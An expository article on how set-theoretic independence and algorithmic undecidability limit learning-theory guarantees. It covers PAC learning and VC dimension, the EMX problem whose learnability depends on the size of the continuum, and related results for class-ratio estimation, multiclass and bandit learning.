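# Undecidability and independence results in learning theory, and what they mean for AI safety guarantees

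## What does it mean for a guarantee about learning to be unprovable or uncomputable?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will also hold for new cases. Its typical result is a guarantee, meaning a theorem that, under stated assumptions about the data and the learner, errors will probably be rare. But *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning task for which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that a successful learner exists. Other researchers have shown that no algorithm can tell, for every task, whether it is learnable.

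These results bear on AI safety because a safety guarantee is also a theorem. It establishes, under listed assumptions, that a system will not behave in a specified bad way, or will do so with at most a stated probability. The guarantee can be about performance on new data, as with a generalization bound, which limits how often a trained model errs on cases it has not seen before. It can also be about training, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's numbers, and establish that the process converges instead of oscillating or growing without bound. A third kind of guarantee might establish that a learned policy, the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions, never leads to a forbidden state.

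### Learning from examples

The standard definition of learnability comes from a 1984 proposal by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. For a spam filter, the definition involves a set of possible messages, a probability distribution over them, and a label for each message. The learner receives a finite sample of labelled messages, drawn independently from the distribution, which it does not know, and outputs a rule for labelling the rest. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate rules that the learner searches, or against which its answer is compared. A proper learner must output a rule from that class.

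A hypothesis class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner meets the following standard. For any error ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, there is a number m(ε, δ) such that, given at least that many examples from any distribution, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class. This number, called the sample complexity, may grow as ε and δ shrink, but it may not depend on the distribution.

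In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) explains why the definition has two parameters. Exact correctness could require the learner to see every rare case, so the definition tolerates a small error. There is also always a chance that the learner will draw an unrepresentative sample, so the definition tolerates a small probability of failure.

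For a finite class the calculation is short. Suppose some rule in the class H is perfect and the learner outputs any rule that fits all m examples. A rule with error above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the rules in H, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm), and this falls to δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

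With a thousand candidate rules, 5% error and 1% failure probability, 231 examples are enough. With a million rules the figure is 369.

The bound is useless for an infinite class, and many simple classes are infinite. One example is the class of thresholds on a line, where each rule has a number a and labels x positive exactly when x ≥ a. This class is infinite but easy to learn. The learner can put its threshold at the smallest positive example in the sample, or label nothing positive if the sample has no positive examples. It then errs only on points between the true threshold and that example. For the error to exceed ε, the whole sample must have missed a stretch of probability at least ε just above the true threshold, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. So (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples suffice, or 93 for the same ε = 5% and δ = 1%.

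Thresholds are easy to learn because they are inflexible. The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures a class's flexibility. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter a single point because a threshold a below the point labels it positive and one above labels it negative. They cannot shatter two points p < q, because no threshold labels p positive and q negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which have a right endpoint as well as a left one, have VC dimension 2. A class that shatters arbitrarily large sets has infinite VC dimension.

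According to the fundamental theorem of PAC learning, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A class with infinite VC dimension can't be learned because, for every m, it shatters some set of 2m points. A learner that sees m examples from that set has no information about at least half of the labels, so for some labelling its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The theorem needs mild conditions that keep the relevant probabilities well defined. As Caro (2021) notes in *Undecidability of Learnability*, it is enough for the class to be countable, meaning that its rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

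In the definition, a "learner" is any function from samples to rules, even one that no computer could evaluate.

### What the axioms leave open

Almost all ordinary mathematics, including learning theory, rests on axioms about sets called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). A statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms neither prove it nor refute it, where refuting a statement means proving its negation.

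Logicians prove independence using models. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a model of ZFC as a mathematical universe in which all the axioms hold. Anything that follows from the axioms is true in every model, so a statement that is true in one model and false in another is independent of them. Euclid's parallel postulate is an older example. It holds in the flat plane and fails in hyperbolic geometry, while the other axioms hold in both, so those axioms can neither prove nor disprove it.

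The best-known independent statement in set theory is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms. They need this assumption because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

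We cannot remove the proviso that ZFC is consistent by proving it within ZFC. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any system that contains elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list, including ZFC. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

### What no algorithm can do

The halting problem is to decide, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually stops when run on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, gives a short proof. Programs are finite texts, so one can number them and give one program's number to another as input. If an algorithm for the halting problem existed, one could use it to write a program H that stops on input x exactly when program number x does not stop on input x. Given its own number as input, H would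 then stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

If a program stops, running it will eventually show this. The difficulty is with programs that never stop, because running one for a finite time can't show that it will never stop.

Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is printing 0 on every input. For any program p, we can write a new program that ignores its input, runs p, and then prints 0. The new program has the property exactly when p halts, so a test for the property would also be a test for halting. The theorem concerns behaviour over unlimited runs. It is easy to check whether a program's text is shorter than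 a hundred lines, or whether the program stops within a thousand steps on a given input.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

The literature uses "undecidable" in two senses. Poonen observes that mathematicians have applied it both to a single statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute and to a family of questions that no algorithm answers, and that the second use is now more common. Caro uses the word in both senses, adding "Gödel" or "Turing" before it where the difference matters. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, uses "axiomatically undecidable" and "algorithmically undecidable". In *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, Taylor (2019) calls the single statement "independent" and keeps "undecidable" for what algorithms cannot do, noting that Ben-David and Hrubeš's group had used "undecidable" for the single statement. Taylor's usage is the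 clearest, so from here on "independent" describes a statement that the given axioms neither prove nor refute, and "undecidable" describes a family of questions that no algorithm answers.

Even with the words fixed, there are four different ways in which a question about learning can resist an answer.

A statement can be independent of ZFC because of the sizes of infinite sets, and the continuum hypothesis is the standard example. Models of ZFC differ over which infinite sets exist and which functions connect them. A learner is usually defined as a function on all possible samples, so when samples come from a large enough infinite set, whether a suitable learner exists can also vary between models. The independence results of 2017 and 2026 are both of this type. In the 2026 paper, Ben-David and colleagues stress that this is very different from the halting problem, because the existence of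 a learner remains undecided even if they allow learners that no computer could run.

A statement about an ordinary program can be true but have no proof in a given system. For example, a program could list the consequences of ZFC and stop if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because the proof would amount to a proof of ZFC's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Calling the statement independent also requires assuming that ZFC does not prove the false claim that the program stops. Logicians usually justify this by assuming that what ZFC proves about whole numbers is true. The example doesn't rely on exotic infinities, since the statement is about the finite steps of a short program.

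Calling an unprovable statement true is more reassuring when the statement is about a program than when it is the continuum hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, points out that a statement of arithmetic can be true in some models of ZFC and false in others only if some of those models contain nonstandard numbers, which are extra objects that satisfy the axioms for whole numbers but come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC may "stop", but only after a nonstandard number of steps. Most specialists in the foundations of mathematics would say that such a model misdescribes the program. They are divided about the continuum hypothesis, and some doubt that it is either true or false. Whether a truth about a program is provable also depends on the axioms chosen. Adding the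 axiom "ZFC is consistent" gives a one-line proof that the search never ends, though the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency.

Only a family of questions can be undecidable, as the halting problem is. Poonen argues that for any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, so a correct algorithm exists even if nobody knows which it is. The same is true of any finite list of questions, since some program prints the right list of answers. It therefore makes no sense to say that the safety of one particular trained network is undecidable. Its safety could still be unprovable in a given system of axioms. Undecidability and unprovability are connected, because an undecidable family always contains particular cases that a sound system of axioms leaves open.

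The reverse does not hold, as a result from physics shows. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studied quantum systems on a square grid and asked whether, at every grid size, some state minimises all the local interaction energies at once. For each number d of basic states available at a grid point, there is a cutoff size such that any system with a minimising state at that size has one at every size. An algorithm can therefore answer the question by checking one finite grid. But Shiraishi also built a system of this type that encodes the search for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this system has a minimising state at every size, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Both results can hold because no algorithm computes the cutoff from d. For the d of the encoded system, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists but cannot prove of any particular number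 that it is one. A correct checking procedure may therefore exist without anyone being able to show which procedure it is.

Finally, a learner can exist as a function but not as an algorithm. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of PAC learning in which both the learner and the rules it outputs must be computable, and showed that finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class can be learned. One class in the paper has a rule for each program number i. The rule labels the number 2i positive, labels 2i + 1 positive if program i stops when run on its own number, and labels everything else negative. Each rule has at most two positive points, so some program computes it, and the class has VC dimension 1. Suppose an algorithm could learn this class properly, meaning that it always outputs a rule from the class. Given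 a large enough sample in which every example is the number 2i marked positive, it would have to output the only rule in the class that fits. Applying that rule to 2i + 1 would reveal whether program i stops, which would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The class can be learned if the algorithm is instead allowed to output any rule with at most two positive points.

In three of these four cases, the limit still allows many individual proofs. If ZFC is consistent, a program that searches for contradictions in ZFC runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. ZFC can still prove that other programs run forever, such as one that repeatedly adds one to a counter and has no instruction to stop.

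## How can learnability depend on the continuum hypothesis?

In 2017 Ben-David and colleagues proved that the learnability of one simple family of sets depends on how many real numbers there are. The learning task is called estimating the maximum, or EMX, and is usually illustrated with a website that shows advertisements. The site's owner knows which people each advertisement appeals to, but not who will visit. The owner wants to use a record of some past visitors to choose the advertisement that will appeal to people in the largest share of visits.

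Taylor gives an example with four possible visitors and three advertisements. The first advertisement appeals to visitors 1 and 4, the second to visitors 2, 3 and 4, and the third to visitors 2 and 3. If the recorded visits are by visitors 2, 4, 2 and 1, the second advertisement is the natural choice because it appeals to the visitor in three of the four visits.

In general, let X be any set, F a family of subsets of X, and P an unknown probability distribution on X. Write P(h) for the probability of a set h, and Opt for the supremum of P(h) over the members h of F, which is the highest probability that members of F reach or come arbitrarily close to. A learner is a function G that takes a finite sequence of points of X and returns a member of F. The family F is EMX-learnable if for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there are a learner G and a sample size m such that, for every allowed P,

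Pr[Opt − P(G(S)) ≥ ε] ≤ δ,

where the sample S consists of m independent draws from P. As in PAC learning, m may not depend on P.

The learner must be proper, since otherwise it could always return X and capture all the probability. The definition also allows only distributions with countable support, meaning that some list of points x₁, x₂, x₃, … carries all the probability. P(h) is then a sum of the probabilities of single points, so it is defined for every set h, however irregular.

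The family in the independence result consists of all finite subsets of the interval [0, 1]. Because P puts all its probability on a list of points, a long enough finite part of the list has probability as close to 1 as one likes, so Opt is 1. The learner must therefore choose a finite set that contains nearly all the probability after seeing m points.

The rule that worked for advertisements doesn't help here, because every finite set that contains the sample covers it perfectly. In *Learnability*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Hilton (2019) explains why the task looks hopeless. Suppose someone picks 3m points at random from [0, 1], and P gives each of them equal probability. The learner sees at most m of these points, so to capture two thirds of the probability it must name at least m that it has not seen. If it adds further random points to its answer, there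 is zero chance that any of them is right.

### The superset game

Ben-David and colleagues replaced this problem with a cooperative game that involves no probability. Alice receives a finite set S of points of X and sends some of them to Bob, who must then name a finite set that contains all of S. They agree on a strategy beforehand. Alice could send all of S, so the question is whether some fixed number of points is enough, however large S is.

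If X is finite, Alice doesn't need to send anything, because Bob can name X itself. If X is the set of whole numbers, she can send the largest member of S. For S = {3, 17, 40} she sends 40, and Bob names {0, 1, 2, …, 40}. The same strategy works for any countable set once the players have numbered its members. Taylor compares it to a problem from the Second World War, in which the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. The highest serial number seen is a simple estimate that condenses all the data into one number.

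A strategy that handles any set of m points by sending at most d of those points is called an m → d monotone compression scheme. If the same d is enough for every m, the family of finite subsets of X has a monotone compression scheme of size d. When X is countably infinite, this family has a scheme of size 1.

The interval [0, 1] is uncountable, and sending the largest number fails there because infinitely many numbers lie below it. But the players may order the numbers however they like, and an unusual ordering can help.

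### One more point for each infinite size

Set theorists write the infinite sizes in increasing order as ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, where ℵ₀ ("aleph-zero") is the size of the set of whole numbers. The continuum is the size of [0, 1], which is also the size of the real line. It is larger than ℵ₀, and the continuum hypothesis is the claim that it equals ℵ₁.

The axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, implies that every set has a well-ordering, an ordering in which each non-empty subset has a first element. A set of size ℵₖ has a well-ordering in which fewer than ℵₖ points come before each point. With ℵ₀ points, this ordering is a numbering, so finitely many points come before each one. With ℵ₁ points, at most countably many do.

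Suppose the continuum hypothesis is true, so that [0, 1] has such an ordering. For every point a, the players also fix in advance a numbered list of the points that come before a. When Alice receives S, she finds the point a of S that comes last in the ordering. The other points of S are all on a's list, because they come before a, and she finds the point b that is furthest along the list among them. She sends a and b. Bob recognises a as the later of the two in the ordering, looks up its list, and names a together with everything on the list up to and including b. This set is finite and contains S.

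The general case follows by induction. In a set of size ℵ₂, Alice again sends the last point of S. The remaining points lie in a set of size at most ℵ₁, where two more points are enough, so she sends three in total. Each step up the alephs adds one point, so the finite subsets of a set of size ℵₖ have a scheme of size k + 1.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that Alice cannot do better. Their lemma says that if the players can compress k + 1 points to k on a set X, they can compress k points to k − 1 on any infinite subset Y of smaller cardinality. The proof starts with all the sets that Bob would name after receiving at most k points, all from Y. There are only as many such messages as there are points in Y, and each set Bob names is finite, so together these sets contain no more points than Y does. Since X is larger than Y, some point x of X lies outside Y and all of these sets.

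If Alice is given k points of Y together with x, her message must include x, because otherwise Bob would receive only points of Y and his answer would miss x. So at most k − 1 points of the message come from Y. To play on Y alone, Alice chooses her message as if x were also in her set, then removes x before sending it. Bob puts x back before he answers.

Applying the lemma repeatedly shows that three points cannot always be compressed to two on a set of size ℵ₂. If they could, two could be compressed to one on a subset of size ℵ₁, and one to none on a subset of size ℵ₀. In this last game Bob receives no message, so he always names the same finite set, which cannot contain every point of an infinite set. The same argument works for every k, so the finite subsets of X have a (k + 2) → (k + 1) scheme exactly when X has size at most ℵₖ.

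Bob's success still depends on the size of X when his task is made easier. Suppose Alice holds p points and sends q of them, and Bob only has to name a finite set that contains at least one of the points she didn't send. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this is impossible if X is larger than ℵₚ₋₂. The exact boundary is not always known. With p = 4 and q = 2, Bob can succeed on a set of size ℵ₁ and cannot on one of size ℵ₃, but the paper leaves the case of ℵ₂ open.

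Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, observed that Alice's rule alone is enough to describe a strategy. For sets of a given size, her rule works exactly when each message could have come from only finitely many sets, since Bob can then name the union of those sets. Hart connected this to a theorem that Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1951, before the learning problem was posed. A set X has size at most ℵₖ if and only if one can divide the sequences of k + 2 points of X into k + 2 parts so that each line parallel to the i-th axis meets the i-th part in finitely many points. For the whole numbers, where k = 0, the first part can hold the pairs (m, n) with m ≤ n and the second the pairs with m > n.

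### From compression to learning and back

A compression scheme can be turned into a learner. Suppose the finite subsets of X have a scheme of size d. Given a sample S, the learner takes every group of at most d points from S, finds the set Bob would name if he received that group, and returns the union of these sets. The union is finite, so the learner is proper.

To bound the probability that the learner misses, draw m + 1 points from P, hide one of them at random, and give the learner the other m. The scheme guarantees that some d of the m + 1 points, sent to Bob, would make him name a set containing all m + 1. If the hidden point is not among those d, the learner can see all of them, and its answer includes everything Bob would name, including the hidden point. So the learner can miss the hidden point only if it is one of the d, which has probability at most d/(m + 1). The hidden point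 is a fresh draw from P that the learner has not seen, so its chance of being missed equals the expected probability outside the learner's answer. Therefore

E[Opt − P(G(S))] ≤ d/(m + 1).

Under the continuum hypothesis d is 2, so 199 samples keep the expected shortfall to at most 2/200, or 1%. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, the chance of a shortfall of 10% or more is then at most 10%. Just 17 samples are enough for the weaker goal of a shortfall below one third with probability at least two thirds.

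The same argument works in ordinary settings. To learn a rectangle in the plane with horizontal and vertical sides, a learner can keep the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest sample points and draw the smallest such rectangle around them. Here d is 4, so 399 samples give an expected shortfall of at most 1%. The case of finite sets differs only because of the strange orderings of [0, 1].

Hilton describes an explicit learner that works if the continuum hypothesis holds. It finds the sample point a that comes last in the well-ordering, then the sample point furthest along a's list, and returns the points on the list up to that one. Its success does not contradict the argument that nobody can guess unseen points, because the learner does not guess at random. The players fix the ordering before P is chosen, every point that P can produce has a place in it, and the last point in a large sample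 will probably come after most of P's probability. The tank estimate works for the same reason.

A learner can also be turned into a compression scheme. Suppose a learner G achieves a shortfall below one third with probability at least two thirds, using n samples. Let m be 3n/2, rounded up. When Bob receives m points, he runs G on every sequence of n of those points, with repetitions allowed. He then names the union of all the results and the m points.

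This gives an (m + 1) → m scheme if Alice can always find a point of S to leave out. Suppose that for some set S of m + 1 points she cannot. Then for each x in S, G's output omits x whenever the sample consists only of other points of S. Let P give equal probability to the points of S. For any sample drawn from P, G's output contains no points of S outside the sample, so it contains at most n of the m + 1 points, which together have less than two thirds of the probability. G's shortfall would then always exceed one third, contradicting the assumption about G.

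Ben-David and colleagues proved that learnability and compressibility are equivalent for every family in which any two members lie inside a third, such as the convex polygons or the finite subsets of a domain X. For finite subsets, a learner that needed only 17 samples would give a 27 → 26 compression scheme, and such a scheme exists only if X has size at most ℵ₂₅. Whether a learner exists therefore depends on the size of its domain.

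### The threshold is not the continuum hypothesis

The two halves together show that the finite subsets of [0, 1] are EMX-learnable exactly when the continuum, 2^ℵ₀, is ℵₖ for some whole number k. This is equivalent to 2^ℵ₀ < ℵ_ω, where ℵ_ω is the first infinite size larger than all of ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The number of samples the learner needs also depends on k.

| Size of the continuum | Points Alice must be able to send | Samples that guarantee an expected shortfall of at most 1% |
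|---|---|---|
| ℵ₁ (continuum hypothesis) | 2 | 199 |
| ℵ₂ | 3 | 299 |
| ℵ₁₀ | 11 | 1,099 |
| above ℵ_ω | no fixed number is enough | no number is enough |

ZFC does not settle which row is correct. Gödel's work gives a model in which the continuum is ℵ₁, and Cohen's forcing method builds others in which it is ℵ₂, ℵ₁₀ or larger than ℵ_ω. (ZFC rules out ℵ_ω itself.) If ZFC is consistent, it therefore neither proves nor refutes that a learner exists. Assuming that a learner exists would still not give a sample size, because ZFC puts no limit on k. The two constructions above show that a learner needs more than 2k/3 samples, and at most 9k + 8, to achieve a shortfall below one third with probability two thirds.

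If the continuum is above ℵ_ω, even very modest learning fails. For any learner that uses n samples and any N greater than n, there are N equally likely points of which the learner captures at most n, by the argument about the set S. With N = 100n, it captures at most 1% of the probability.

Popular accounts often misstate the result. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, a commentary in *Nature*, wrote that the finite subsets of the unit interval are learnable "if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true". Live Science's *Mathematicians Discovered a Computer Problem that No One Can Ever Solve* likewise reported that learning is possible only if the hypothesis holds. The hypothesis implies learnability but isn't necessary for it. If the continuum is ℵ₂, for example, the hypothesis is false, but 299 samples are still enough.

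The continuum hypothesis is equivalent to the existence of a scheme of size 2, which is a more specific condition than learnability. Hart calls the condition for learnability the Weak Continuum Hypothesis and states it without alephs: the infinite subsets of the real line come in only finitely many sizes. This weaker hypothesis is also independent of ZFC, so the popular accounts are right that the axioms leave learnability open.

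### Why no quantity like the VC dimension decides EMX

Researchers had hoped to find a quantity that characterizes learnability in more general settings, as the VC dimension does for PAC learning. Ben-David and colleagues showed that no quantity with what they call finite character can do this for EMX. A dimension D has finite character if, whenever D is at least d, finitely many points of X and finitely many members of F are enough to demonstrate it. The VC dimension has finite character. For example, to show that it is at least 3, it is enough to give three points and eight members of the class that label them in all eight possible ways.

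The requirement matters because, without it, the size of the smallest monotone compression scheme would count as a characterising number for EMX. But proving that no scheme of size 2 exists means ruling out every possible function from pairs of points to finite sets, and no finite collection of points and sets can do that.

The proof by Ben-David and colleagues uses a formal version of finite character, in which ZFC must prove a property of X and F equivalent to a formula whose quantifiers range only over the points of X and the members of F. They took two models of ZFC, one contained in the other, with the same whole numbers and the same real numbers. The continuum hypothesis holds in the larger model, and the continuum is above ℵ_ω in the smaller one. The size of the continuum can differ between the models because two sets have the same size when some function pairs off their members, and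 only the larger model contains a function that pairs off the real numbers with the members of a set of size ℵ₁.

Both models contain the same finite sets of real numbers, so a formula that refers only to the points of X and the members of F has the same truth value in both. Yet 17 samples are enough to learn the family to within one third in the larger model, while no number of samples is enough in the smaller one. A property of finite character holds either in both models or in neither, so no dimension of this type can be finite exactly when a family is EMX-learnable. This argument works only because the two models share X and F. Taylor's summary omits this condition, so its claim that such formulas have the same truth value in all models of ZFC is too strong.

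The same reasoning shows that a class's PAC learnability cannot change between the two models, at least when the distributions have countable support, because its VC dimension is the same in both. The ordinary guarantee for a spam filter therefore does not depend on the size of the continuum in the way that EMX learnability does.

A learning task can also lack a dimension for reasons unrelated to set theory. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, studied learners that see draws from an unknown distribution and must output a distribution close to it. For each whole number k ≥ 1, one can define the class of distributions that put probability 1 − 1/k on 0 and spread the other 1/k evenly over some finite set of positive whole numbers. This class is not learnable for any k, because at high accuracy the learner would have to work out most of an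 arbitrarily large finite set.

No dimension backed by finite evidence can characterise learnability here, and the proof uses neither the continuum nor provability. Suppose one did. Each of these classes would have infinite dimension, so for each k some finite part of the k-th class would show that the dimension is at least k. The union of these finite parts would then have infinite dimension and be unlearnable. But the union is learnable, which is a contradiction. For any error ε, the distribution that always produces 0 is within ε of every distribution in the parts with k ≥ 1/ε. The remaining parts contain only finitely many distributions, and finite classes are always learnable.

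That proof left open whether a separate dimension could exist for each level of accuracy. Lechner and Ben-David (2026) ruled out this possibility as well in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning*. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a similar construction for tasks in which an input can have several acceptable labels. No general test of the VC type separates the learnable classes from the rest in these tasks, but a particular class can still have a short proof of learnability. The union of finite parts is one example.

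### Functions instead of algorithms

Taylor reports that when the EMX paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Ben-David and colleagues attributed the independence to their definition of a learner, which requires "the existence of a learning function rather than the existence of a learning algorithm". The learner for finite sets uses a well-ordering of [0, 1]. The axiom of choice implies that such an ordering exists but gives no rule for telling which of two numbers comes first. Hart has since shown that no learner for this family can satisfy Borel measurability, a regularity condition that functions in everyday mathematics meet.

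Defining learners as arbitrary functions is useful because it separates how many examples a task needs from how much computation it needs. In PAC learning, it also leads to the clean characterisation of learnability by VC dimension.

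## Which other learning problems does set theory leave open, and what settles them?

EMX is an unusual task, but researchers have since proved that four other kinds of learning show the same dependence on set theory. Reyzin had suggested that others might in a 2019 commentary on the EMX result. Three of the proofs embed EMX for finite sets in another problem. That version of EMX is learnable exactly when the domain is smaller than ℵ_ω. The fourth proof, from 2026, uses a different method and applies to a class of VC dimension 2.

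### Estimating a proportion

A pollster may want to know what share of voters support a candidate without caring how each person votes. Fish and Reyzin (2020) turned this into a learning problem in *On the Complexity of Learning a Class Ratio from Unlabeled Data*. An unknown rule c from a hypothesis class labels every point positive or negative. The learner receives a sample of unlabelled points and the fraction of them that c labels positive. It must return a rule from the class whose overall share of positives is within ε of c's share.

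This would be easy if the learner could return any rule, because it could label each point positive with probability equal to the fraction of positives in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, 1,060 points would give an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. But random labeling is not a plausible model of how people vote, so Fish and Reyzin concentrate on proper learners.

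ZFC can neither prove nor refute that a proper class-ratio learner exists for the class in which each rule labels a finite subset of [0, 1] positive. One half of the proof shows that such a learner would solve EMX. Fish and Reyzin allow only distributions with finite support, so some finite set contains all the probability. Given a sample and the fraction 1, the learner must return a finite set that contains nearly all the probability, which is what EMX requires.

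For the other half, suppose that an EMX learner exists. The class-ratio learner first looks for a union of at most 8/ε + 1 intervals that contains the right fraction of the sample. Such a union exists because at most 4/ε points can have probability ε/4 or more. The learner can put small intervals around some of these heavy points and make up the rest of the target from stretches of lighter points, each of which changes the total only slightly. Unions of a fixed number of intervals have finite VC dimension, so a union that matches the sample also roughly matches the distribution. Finally, the EMX learner replaces each interval with a finite set that has almost the same probability.

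If the domain is the whole numbers instead of [0, 1], the finite subsets have an efficient class-ratio learner, even though their VC dimension is infinite. Fish and Reyzin also proved that every class of finite VC dimension is class-ratio learnable. Independence can therefore arise only for classes that are not PAC learnable.

### Classification with many labels

With two labels, requiring a proper learner does not change which classes are learnable, because a learner can return any rule in the class that fits the data. In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz constructed a class with infinitely many labels that some learner can learn but no proper learner can. In *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (2025), Asilis, Devic and colleagues adapted this construction to embed EMX.

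Their class has one rule for each finite set B of points in [0, 1]. The rule gives every point in B a blank label and every other point a label that identifies B. A learner that sees one non-blank label therefore knows the rule. If a large sample contains only blanks, the points with non-blank labels probably have little total probability, so the learner should predict a blank for nearly all points drawn from the distribution. A proper learner can do this only by choosing a finite set B that contains nearly all the probability. The class therefore has a proper learner exactly when the finite subsets of [0, 1] are EMX-learnable, which ZFC does not settle.

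An improper learner can predict a blank for every point. Adding this rule to the class makes the class properly learnable, whatever the size of the domain. Any finite part of the original class is also properly learnable. On a domain of size ℵ_ω or more, enlarging a class can therefore end proper learnability, and enlarging it again can restore it. By contrast, adding rules to a class can never lower its VC dimension.

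The added rule also doesn't change how the class can label any finite set of points, because some rule in the original class already labels all of them blank. Therefore, no test based only on how a class labels finite sets of points can identify the properly learnable classes.

A learner that knows the distribution of the unlabelled points can avoid the problem without changing the class. It can run an improper learner and return the rule in the class that disagrees least with that learner's output. The true rule is in the class, so the returned rule is at least as close to the output as the true rule is. By the triangle inequality, the error at most doubles. Knowing the distribution thus helps the learner find a rule in the class, but Asilis and colleagues also showed that it never makes a class learnable that no method could learn without it, and that in the worst case it reduces the number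 of examples by at most roughly a logarithmic factor.

### Bandits, with and without noise

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of a set of options, called arms, and observes its reward. The learner knows a class of possible reward functions and must find an arm whose reward is within ε of the best. The number of pulls it needs may depend on ε but not on which function is the true one. In *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, Hanneke and Yang (2023) studied noiseless rewards, where pulling the same arm always gives the same reward. They constructed a class of reward functions on the real numbers whose learnability is independent of ZFC.

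The construction gives each finite set h an arm whose reward increases with P(h), where P is the unknown distribution of an EMX problem. Finding a nearly optimal arm therefore means finding a finite set with nearly all the probability. To get a sample, the learner pulls other arms at random and converts each exact reward into a draw from P, or from a distribution close to P. Anyone with an EMX learner can thus solve the bandit problem.

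The converse took more work to prove because a bandit learner might pull the arm for h and learn P(h) exactly, which a finite sample from P does not reveal. Hanneke and Yang suppressed the information in those rewards. They showed that the sequence of arms the learner pulls still yields a weak monotone compression scheme, the kind of strategy Alice and Bob use in the superset game, and hence an EMX learner. The same independence result holds if the goal is low regret, meaning the average reward lost during learning must shrink towards zero.

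The construction relies on exact rewards, since a single real number can encode a whole sample point. Hanneke and Yang asked whether noise would make a general test of learnability possible. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, found such a test for learners that must cope with arbitrary noise of average zero. For a class F of reward functions and a tolerance α, let

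γ(F, α) = sup_p inf_{f ∈ F} Pr[f(a) ≥ sup f − α],

where p ranges over probability distributions on the arms and a is an arm drawn from p. This is the best chance of picking a nearly optimal arm blindly that one can guarantee for every f in F. The class is learnable with arbitrary noise if and only if γ(F, α) is positive for every α between 0 and 1.

If γ is positive, the learner can draw many arms from a suitable p, pull each one repeatedly, and keep the arm with the highest average reward. If γ(F, α/2) = 1%, for instance, drawing 530 arms gives a 99.5% chance that at least one is within α/2 of the best.

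If a learner succeeds after T pulls with probability at least 1 − δ, then γ must be positive. The learner must succeed even when every reward is 0 or 1, since noise can produce such rewards with any average between 0 and 1. If we replace each reward with a fair coin flip, there is a 2^(−T) chance that the flips match the rewards the arms would have given. The learner therefore returns a good arm with probability at least (1 − δ)·2^(−T), whichever function is the true one. The distribution of the arms it returns when given coin flips thus shows that γ is positive.

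For K arms with unrestricted rewards, γ is 1/K. It is zero for the class of functions on the whole numbers that assign reward 1 to one number and 0 to all others. Any distribution gives some numbers arbitrarily little probability, so blind guessing has no guaranteed minimum chance of success, and the class isn't learnable.

Zero noise is one of the cases the learner must handle, so any class that passes the test is also learnable from noiseless rewards. The test is possible because noise excludes learners that depend on decoding exact numbers. It determines whether a class is learnable, but not how many pulls learning takes. For a given γ, Hanneke and Wang found classes that need about log(1/γ) pulls, classes that need about 1/γ, and classes at every level in between, up to logarithmic factors.

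Restricting noiseless rewards to 0 or 1 also helps. For this case, Hanneke and Yang characterised the optimal number of pulls using a quantity related to the teaching dimension, the number of well-chosen examples needed to single out a rule.

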